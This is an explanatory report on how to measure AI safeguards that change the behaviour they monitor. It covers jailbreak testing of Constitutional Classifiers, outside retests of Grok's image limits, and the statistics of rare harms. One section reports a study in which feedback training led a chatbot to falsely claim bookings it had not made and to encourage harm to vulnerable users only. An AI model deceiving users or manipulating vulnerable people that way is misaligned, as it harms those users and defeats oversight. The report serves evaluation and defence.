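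*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". A developer may therefore retrain a safeguard, find that nothing changes, and mistake this for evidence that no better safeguard exists. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, stable and optimal rules are close together when the data respond only weakly to the rule. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic stress that the two can be far apart in general, and develop ways to search for the optimal rule directly.

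The theory assumes that using the same rule twice produces the same data. People often remember how a system treated them, so if a chatbot returns to last year's filter, its users will not behave as they did last year.

### Medical scores that fail because they work

Hospitals use scores to warn staff about patients who are likely to deteriorate. A common measure of such a score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1.

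Suppose a score marks 100 of 1,000 patients as high-risk. Before staff see the scores, 40 of those 100 deteriorate, as do 45 of the other 900, and the AUC is 0.70. Staff then start treating the high-risk patients early, and only 10 of them deteriorate. The AUC drops to 0.54, hardly better than guessing, although acting on the score has spared 30 patients. A hospital that withdrew the score for poor accuracy would lose that benefit. If it retrained the score on the new data instead, the high-risk group would seem to need no special treatment, and the deterioration could return.

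A harmful score can look better after a hospital starts using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical centre that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy. It uses a model to predict who will live at least six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they go untreated, even though radiotherapy would help them most because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

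In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive that long with radiotherapy but 20 without it. If everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. If the centre follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of them die within six months. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the model correctly predicted that these patients would do badly, and withholding treatment made their outcomes worse.

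Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad news depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Before the model | With the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated nobody | Treats patients with the worst outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treated everybody | Treats patients with the worst outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treated nobody | Treats patients with the best outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
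| Treated everybody | Treats patients with the best outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |

These results apply to a simplified case with only two kinds of patient. Most hospitals previously treated some patients and not others, so they can't read the answer directly from the table.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove something similar about calibration, which means that among patients given a 30% risk, 30% have the outcome. In their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect. They criticise the FDA's guiding principles for planned updates because the monitoring these describe seems to centre on predictive performance. Their preferred test is a cluster-randomised trial that gives some caregivers access to the model and others none, and compares how their patients fare.

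A chatbot developer could misjudge a safeguard in the same way. If software flags users who may be heading for a crisis, and the chatbot then helps some of them avoid one, those flags will look like false alarms.

### What users teach the next model

Feedback can also change the model itself. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train and to judge the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown in simulation that training on user feedback can produce behaviour worse than flattery (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

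The researchers started with a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and repeatedly trained it on positive and negative reactions from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for drug use, violence or theft, and the chatbot learned to give it.

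In the second setting, Williams, Carroll and colleagues also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored no worse than the original. An average over all users would also hide most of the problem, since a failure affecting every vulnerable user would appear in only 2% of conversations.

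Two remedies worked poorly. The first, making safety examples up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The other used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The new behaviour was harder for the second model to recognise.

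The experiment shows that training on user reactions can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this would happen in a real product. No real people took part. The researchers had a model describe the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent, though they report that the result did not depend on telling the chatbot this. They also acknowledge that another setting, in which users who took harmful advice went on to have a good experience, was unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

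Users can shape the next model without rating anything. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) use "iterative deployment" for a loop in which people publish the answers they like and a developer trains its next model on them. In their experiment, a small model attempted 1,000 planning problems of each of three types, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program kept the correct solutions, and the researchers trained the next version on them. After five rounds, the number of problems solved had roughly tripled for two types and increased fivefold for the third.

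Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on the selected answers is a special case of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Let r be 1 for an answer that someone keeps and 0 for one that they discard, and let π(y | x) be the model's probability of giving answer y to request x. A standard method of reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction of the average of

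r × ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the answer more probable. Discarded answers contribute nothing, so the result has the same direction as ordinary training on the kept answers. The people who decide what to publish are in effect setting a reward that nobody has written down, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that it could conflict with the model's safety training.

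A small preference for publishing flattering answers can compound quickly. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering, users publish 3% of the flattering answers and 1% of the others, and each new model exactly imitates the published mixture. The flattering share rises to 25% in the next model, then 50%, then 75%. A real developer would also train on many other texts, which would slow or stop this growth.

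The proof shows that a hidden reward exists, but not that it is harmful. In the experiment, the program that selected the answers could check whether each plan worked, so selection improved the model. Real users also publish answers because they are funny, shocking or agreeable, and Corrêa and colleagues did not test how selecting answers for those reasons would affect safety.

### What a holdout can repair

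Keeping a holdout on the old version solves some of these problems. If the developer with the adjustable filter kept a group at a fixed strictness of 15, incidents there, scaled to the same number of users, would be 0, 20 and 40 as attack pressure rose from 60 to 80 to 100. The rest of the service would have 20 each time. In the last week, 5 extra points of strictness would have prevented 20 incidents, or 4 per point, which is the correct effect. (This assumes that attackers don't move to whichever group has the looser filter.)

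A holdout also keeps providing data that the new safeguard has not influenced. A hospital that withholds a risk score from randomly chosen wards can see how patients there fare without it, and can retrain the model on those wards' records without mistaking successful treatment for low risk. But the old version may have feedback problems too. If the old filter blocked the same requests as the new one, the developer learns nothing about those requests from the holdout and still needs random audits.

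The holdout has to stay separate from the loop. If the developer keeps retraining the old version on conversations with the new one, the two versions will become more alike and the measured difference will shrink. Even if the old version is frozen, it becomes a less useful comparison as its users hear about the new one from friends or get frustrated with an outdated product and leave.

A holdout cannot correct a bad measure of success, and OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update could not either. The developer has to measure something the chatbot was not trained to increase, such as whether the tickets it reports booking exist.

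An average over the holdout can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose a service has a million users, keeps 1% of them as a holdout, and 2% of all users are vulnerable. A new model raises the share of vulnerable users who are harmed from 5% to 10%, while the share for everyone else stays at 5%. The overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, and the developer has less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting that increase. If the developer decides in advance to examine vulnerable users separately, and can identify them, the 200 in the holdout give it about a nine-in-ten chance of detecting the harm.

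## Revising safeguards against people who adapt

People who want something a safeguard forbids will adapt to it. When a filter stops them, they may rephrase the request, wait until the developer relaxes the filter, or take the request to another company's model. The developer's estimate of the share of attacks the filter blocks can therefore be accurate at first and badly wrong a month later, even if the filter hasn't changed.

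Suppose attackers use two techniques. The filter blocks 99% of attempts with the common one and 20% of attempts with the rare one. If 95% of the attempts in a test use the common technique, the block rate is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.95

Attackers then learn which technique works and switch to it. When half of all attempts use the rare technique, the block rate is

0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.20 ≈ 0.60

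Attackers can also keep trying. Someone with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The filter's measured block rate can rise even if the filter hasn't improved. For example, if the most skilled attackers leave for a rival's model, only clumsy attempts remain, and the filter blocks nearly all of them.

### Fixed tests, adaptive tests and observed misuse

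A fixed test set is a list of attacks that the developer runs against each version of a safeguard to estimate what share of them it blocks. The test is inexpensive and repeatable, and it can show whether a revision has allowed a previously blocked attack to work again. But it provides little evidence about attacks that are not on the list, and a model may recognise the test.

In an adaptive test, people or programs attack the safeguard, see what fails and try something else. Testers use the results to estimate how much time, skill and money attackers like those in the test would need to break the safeguard. A successful attack proves that the safeguard can be broken, while a failed attack is weaker evidence that it is secure, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

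Observed misuse means misuse that the developer or outsiders find in real use. It is the only one of these measures that records what people actually do, but it misses attackers who succeed unnoticed. It can also mislead when the developer tightens or loosens safeguards as attacks increase or decrease.

Safeguards that do well on fixed tests often do much worse against adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Sometimes a filter fails even on a fixed test when the examples are less obvious. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested a public prompt-injection filter that caught all three standard jailbreak phrases but none of 19 bundles of files containing attacks. The test was small, and the filter read only the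 first part of each long bundle, so it may not have reached some of the attacks.

Adaptive tests can also show progress that a pass-or-fail result would miss. In earlier tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, needed minutes to find a way around a model's safety rules. By late 2025 it needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, according to UKTN (2025), though it still got past every system it tested.

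### Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to production

Anthropic has published figures for several versions of one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are AI models that read conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. A universal jailbreak matters more than one leaked answer because building a weapon takes many steps.

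*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 405 people were invited to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. In a sample of the attackers' prompts, 0.5% succeeded against the prototype, compared with 14% when Claude had only its safety training. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

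Willison was disappointed that Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks, because a partial one also exposes a gap. Nine reports described jailbreaks that got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions.

The researchers then built an improved version with smaller classifiers, trained on many more examples of harmless requests. On a fixed set of synthetic attacks, Claude blocked over 95% with these classifiers and 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though this could be due to chance. The classifiers increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

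These figures are for a version that covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's wider scope, the improved classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The fixed set of attacks was a better test than most because it included kinds of attack that the researchers had kept out of training. But they used their jailbreak data to choose the classifiers' thresholds, which may have made the result look better than it should. The people who had attacked the prototype also never attacked the new version.

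In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to try to get its system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants who got past at least one question, and about 3,700 hours of effort. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

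This is consistent with the 95% figure, because a filter can stop 19 of every 20 attacks on a list and a determined person can still get past it within a week. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to find that out by following the instructions.

Further testing exposed weaknesses in judging the user's message and the model's answer separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both together. This took more compute, so they added a lighter first check that sends only suspicious conversations to the combined classifier. They measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions.

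| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| With a cheap first check | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic reports a large and believable drop in the extra computing required, from 23.7% for the first version to about 1% for the final one.

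The gain in robustness is less certain. If attempts were independent and the final version were no better than the older system, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the version with the low-compute first check, but experts outside the reward programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote.

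The final version's refusal rate comes from a month of shadow running, which is much better evidence than 5,000 conversations. The rate was 0.05%, about 32% lower than the older system's 0.073% in the like-for-like table. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares 0.05% with the original 0.38%. Both intermediate versions in the table refused less than the final one.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and the filter OpenAI used on requests to GPT-5. AISI ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans. Banning accounts after repeated flags is itself a safeguard, so a test without bans understates the difficulty for an ordinary attacker. AISI recommends that developers watch for suspicious patterns across many requests.

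*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that every major evaluation should have an expiry date, because developers learn to pass it and new attacks make it obsolete. Within ten days of its publication, once the public test had ended, the 95% figure for Constitutional Classifiers was of limited use for judging robustness.

### Grok's image restrictions

The developer organised most of the testing of Constitutional Classifiers, whereas outsiders publicly retested each fix to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users were getting Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and many of the pictures appeared on Musk's social network, X.

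On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the standalone Grok app still made pictures for people who didn't pay. The restriction made abusers easier to identify, but paying users could continue.

On 14 January the company announced technical limits to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* reports that the limits also applied to paying users, and that xAI would block such images in places where they are illegal. Musk publicly asked whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation. TechSpot reports that The Verge soon found such edits still worked in Britain, where the location block applied.

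On 19 January AI Forensics, a European non-profit organisation, analysed 2,000 user conversations. Euronews (2026) reports that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, and that the restrictions on X did not hold on Grok's own website. Because the conversations are records of actual use, they show what people were doing as well as what was possible. The analysis alone doesn't show how many of the images depicted real people without their consent, or whether there were fewer such images than before.

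Nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the reporters warned that the subjects did not consent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many of them. xAI replied to questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

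Some regulators had already responded to the announcement. Ofcom, the British media regulator, called it "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. Officials in the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok, and on 26 January the European Commission announced an investigation, according to LexisNexis's copy of the Reuters report. Ofcom's response was the safest because it acknowledged the change without treating it as proof that it had worked. Before lifting a block, a regulator could repeat the outsiders' tests on every app and website where the system is available.

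### Where blocked users go

The fall in images on Grok's public account probably reduced harm, since a humiliating picture does more damage when strangers can see it. But some users may have moved to the private chatbot, where nobody outside the company could count the images. Displacement occurs when a safeguard, instead of preventing misuse, moves it to another part of the same product, to a competitor, or to a model that people run on their own computers.

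A company can't measure displacement to a competitor from its own logs. Suppose company A randomly gives a stricter filter to half of the accounts that it has previously flagged for scams. It sends company B two lists of scrambled identifiers, one for each half, and B returns only the number of scams it detected from each list:

| | Old filter | Stricter filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams through A | 100 | 40 | −60 |
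| Scams through B | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Total | 110 | 70 | −40 |

Company A records 60 fewer scams, but 20 of those have moved to company B. To measure this shift, the companies would have to define and detect scams the same way, and they would still miss people who open accounts under new names or run a model at home. Without random assignment, the companies could share weekly counts of each kind of misuse and the date of every safeguard change. That would be easier to organise, but a rise at B after a change at A could be a coincidence.

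In 2026 Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and promised to tell the US government quickly about significant ones (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). These plans would help companies and governments decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, but measuring whether blocked misuse moves elsewhere would also require counts of misuse.

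### The case for patching quickly

Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public test. It argues that in ordinary use it could spot users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them and close any bypass they find. The benefit depends heavily on how quickly it does this. If attackers take 30 days on average to find a new bypass after each fix, and the developer takes 10 days to close it, a bypass is open 10 / 40 = 25% of the time. If the developer takes 2 days, a bypass is open 2 / 32, or about 6%, of the time.

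But the developer can't fix a bypass it doesn't know about. Users whom a filter wrongly refuses complain at once, while an attacker who gets through has good reason to keep quiet. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, handed a journalist over to a weaker model in response to the question "What is protein?" The fault was gone by the time the journalist's article, *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, appeared in Understanding AI.

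Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure comes from a fixed test of a single technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless programming requests than before.

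According to Anthropic, the patch prevented very little harm. Several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the one demonstration attack in the report. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find those flaws. Anthropic had an interest in describing the bypass as minor, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, because it bears on what a blocked attacker would do next.

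Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak partly by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do with available tools. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

Displacement is therefore a weak objection to patching a model that is far ahead of its rivals, because a blocked attacker has no equally capable model to switch to. The objection is stronger when many models can do the same thing, but even then it doesn't justify every company leaving the weakness unpatched. If five companies each allow something harmful because the other four do, one company may achieve almost nothing by blocking it alone, but all five could prevent most of the harm by blocking it together.

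## What a period without incidents shows about rare harms

A developer that has just released a model or patched a bypass will probably see no incidents of a rare harm for a while, even if the system is unsafe. How much the absence of incidents should reassure the developer depends mostly on how many chances the harm had to occur and on what the developer already knew about the system.

### The rule of three

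Suppose a harm occurs with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations contain no case of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

To find the highest rate that n quiet conversations leave plausible, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate after n trials without an incident is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, n trials would pass without an incident less than 5% of the time. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. If one incident has occurred in n trials, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n.

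A harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) of not appearing in a pilot of one million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion. If the pilot contains no cases, the 95% upper bound on the harm's rate is about 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 cases in a billion conversations. To lower the bound to one in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a case.

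Showing that a safeguard reduces such a harm takes even more data. Detecting that a safeguard halves a rate of one in 10 million would take about 470 million conversations in each group, by the formula for A/B tests.

### Repeated users and missed incidents

The rule assumes independent trials, and conversations often aren't independent. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 users with 20 each, and the harm depends entirely on the user, with a few people triggering it every time and everyone else never triggering it. The pilot has then tested only 50,000 people, and the bound is 3/50,000, or 60 in a million, which is 20 times weaker. Most harms will fall between this case and full independence.

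The same problem affects tests built from templates. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from AI agents, derives its cases from 76 tasks. Cases from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so it calculates uncertainty by resampling whole tasks rather than single cases. A one-week pilot similarly provides weak evidence about anything that varies by week, such as a new scam.

Missed incidents weaken the bound too. If a monitor detects a fraction d of harmful conversations, the bound becomes 3/(dn). With a monitor that detects one case in ten, a bound of 3 in a million becomes 30 in a million. The developer can estimate d by planting known examples in the traffic and counting how many the monitor flags. If the monitor can't detect some kind of failure, d is zero for that kind, and no number of conversations without a flagged incident gives a bound on its rate.

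### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies of the system running continuously.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not feasibly establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They found that models that predict future reliability from the failures engineers have fixed so far also need excessive testing.

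Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how likely the next period is to be quiet. If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts with no prior belief about that rate, the probability of getting through a further time t after a quiet time t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A year without failures therefore justifies only 50% confidence in a second year without failures, and 95% confidence in only about the next 19 days. If the weeks in which OpenAI saw no serious circumvention by its long-horizon model were the only evidence, they would likewise justify only 50% confidence in an equally long period without any.

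Engineers usually have other evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it has to be very strong. If a system needs to have even odds of running for a million hours without failing, and engineers can test it for only 1,000, they essentially have to believe before testing that it meets the requirement. A good development method doesn't provide that much confidence. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five projects, that chance is about 86%.

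Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a set of test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults appear first, so those that remain are rarer and removing each one helps less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and the only way to rule this out seems to be another long period without failures.

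The software may still meet its target, but no one can know whether it does. Aviation authorities responded by certifying software on the quality of its development, without requiring a measured failure rate. British nuclear guidance instead barred designers from assuming that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant has to have other protection.

### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

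Driverless cars provide the best measurements of rare harm from a deployed AI system, because serious crashes leave records and human drivers provide a comparison. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The rule of three then gives

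3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years (Strigini, 2021) just to show that it is no worse than the average driver, and only if nobody died in that time. A single death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

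Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It did so by running its service, so most of the evidence arrived after the public had already been exposed. The counts below follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
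|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The record is enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than local human drivers do on average. Because Waymo's cars had only three such crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance.

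Waymo's driving record can't yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately. At the national average rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% confidence standard. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes rural roads and motorways.

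Waymo's benchmark covers everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. It therefore compares Waymo with existing traffic, which may be the right comparison for a city. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober, attentive taxi driver needs a different one. Waymo says nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

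The age of the cars seems to matter less. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo across 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

The benchmark rate of serious crashes is four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but can't yet adjust for the time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities have little snow.

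Waymo also classifies a crash as serious only if the police report confirms it, and some reports cannot be obtained. The count may therefore omit some serious crashes, and it is so small that three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. But the benchmark would have to be nearly 20 times too high for Waymo to be no better than human drivers, and none of these objections suggests an error that large.

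**Software updates.** The figures combine all of Waymo's software and hardware versions. This is reasonable for judging the service so far, but a passenger rides with the latest version. If that version were as dangerous as an average human driver, one would expect 2.1 serious crashes in its first 10 million miles, with a 12% chance of none. Showing that an update had not made the cars ten times as dangerous as Waymo's own average would take about 27 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week in an earlier edition of its figures, so this would take nearly seven weeks, and Waymo might release another update before then.

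Waymo acknowledges that dividing the miles among versions would weaken the statistics. It relies on tests and a written safety case to approve each release, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process. The record is good evidence that the process has worked so far, but whether the process will catch the next bad update depends on how closely that update resembles earlier ones.

### When a quiet stage justifies a larger one

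Staged release assumes that safe operation at one scale justifies operation at the next. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how large the next stage can be.

They start from a probability P that the system has no fault capable of causing the mishap in question. P has to come from evidence gathered before operation, such as verification, simulated driving and tests on closed tracks. With probability 1 − P, the system has a fault that causes mishaps at an unknown rate. Let x be the chance that a system with this fault would have got through its past operation without a mishap. If the next stage is k times as long as all past operation, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it will be free of mishaps:

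[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Nobody knows x, so Bishop and colleagues assume the value that makes a quiet next stage least likely. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, that value is about 0.69, and the probability of a quiet next stage is 0.94. In this worst case, a fault had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far but has only a 16% chance of staying hidden through the next stage, which is five times as long.

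The table gives the P that a developer needs for a chosen probability of a quiet next stage:

| Length of next stage, relative to past operation | For 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The same | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 times | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the bottom row, past operation adds almost nothing, so a developer who wants 95% confidence must already be about 95% sure that the system is free of the fault. In the top row, it adds enough that a developer who is only 50% sure of this can have 95% confidence in a stage one-fifth as long as everything before it.

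These percentages apply to one stage at a time. If the developer with P = 0.5 goes through ten such stages, total operation grows about sixfold, and the chance of at least one mishap could be as high as 35%. A developer could therefore take steps that each look cautious and still run a large overall risk.

"Length" here means the amount of use, so fast growth shortens the time for which the confidence holds. Suppose a chatbot developer has P = 0.92 and runs a canary release on 1% of its traffic for ten days without incident. The canary handles as much use as one-tenth of a day of full traffic. It would justify 95% confidence for only five times that much use, which is the first 12 hours of a full release.

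Prior evidence can reduce the amount of driving needed to prove a car safe, but only if it is strong. Bishop and colleagues report that someone already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. The figure comes from an approach to combining road tests with other evidence, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues developed in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

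The calculation also requires that the system and its use stay the same, and that mishaps are independent. Bishop and colleagues think this could hold for a driverless truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, it holds at most for short periods between upgrades. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that carries evidence over from an older version to a newer one, but this work assumes the change was an improvement, which is often what a developer needs to find out. A single mishap destroys the confidence completely, and the method can't yet be used to calculate how much confidence safe operation afterward would restore.

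By late 2025, Britain's AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, so a chatbot developer would have trouble justifying any substantial P for misuse. Bishop and colleagues allow a weaker starting point, confidence that the failure rate is too low to matter during the next stage. That confidence might be reasonable for an accidental harm that has not appeared in extensive replay, if the next stage is short.

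### Forecasting rare replies from common requests

An incident record shows only whether the harm occurred in each conversation. But language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each request by measuring the chance that it produces the unwanted answer, called its elicitation probability, p.

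In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest p. The method estimates how high these will be:

1. Measure p for each request in a small sample.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to requests too rare to appear in the sample.

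The straight line is an assumption about the tail, the rare extreme end of the distribution. Statistical theory shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −log p for the worst request by the same factor. If that factor is 2, for example:

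| Number of requests | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log₁₀ p for the worst request | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that it gets a harmful answer | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The developer could forecast the last column by measuring p instead.

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000, and tested this on four Claude models. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence.

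When forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, the method was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the settings. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands, although many of the probabilities were so small that even errors this large made little practical difference. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the top ten.

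In a smaller test that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

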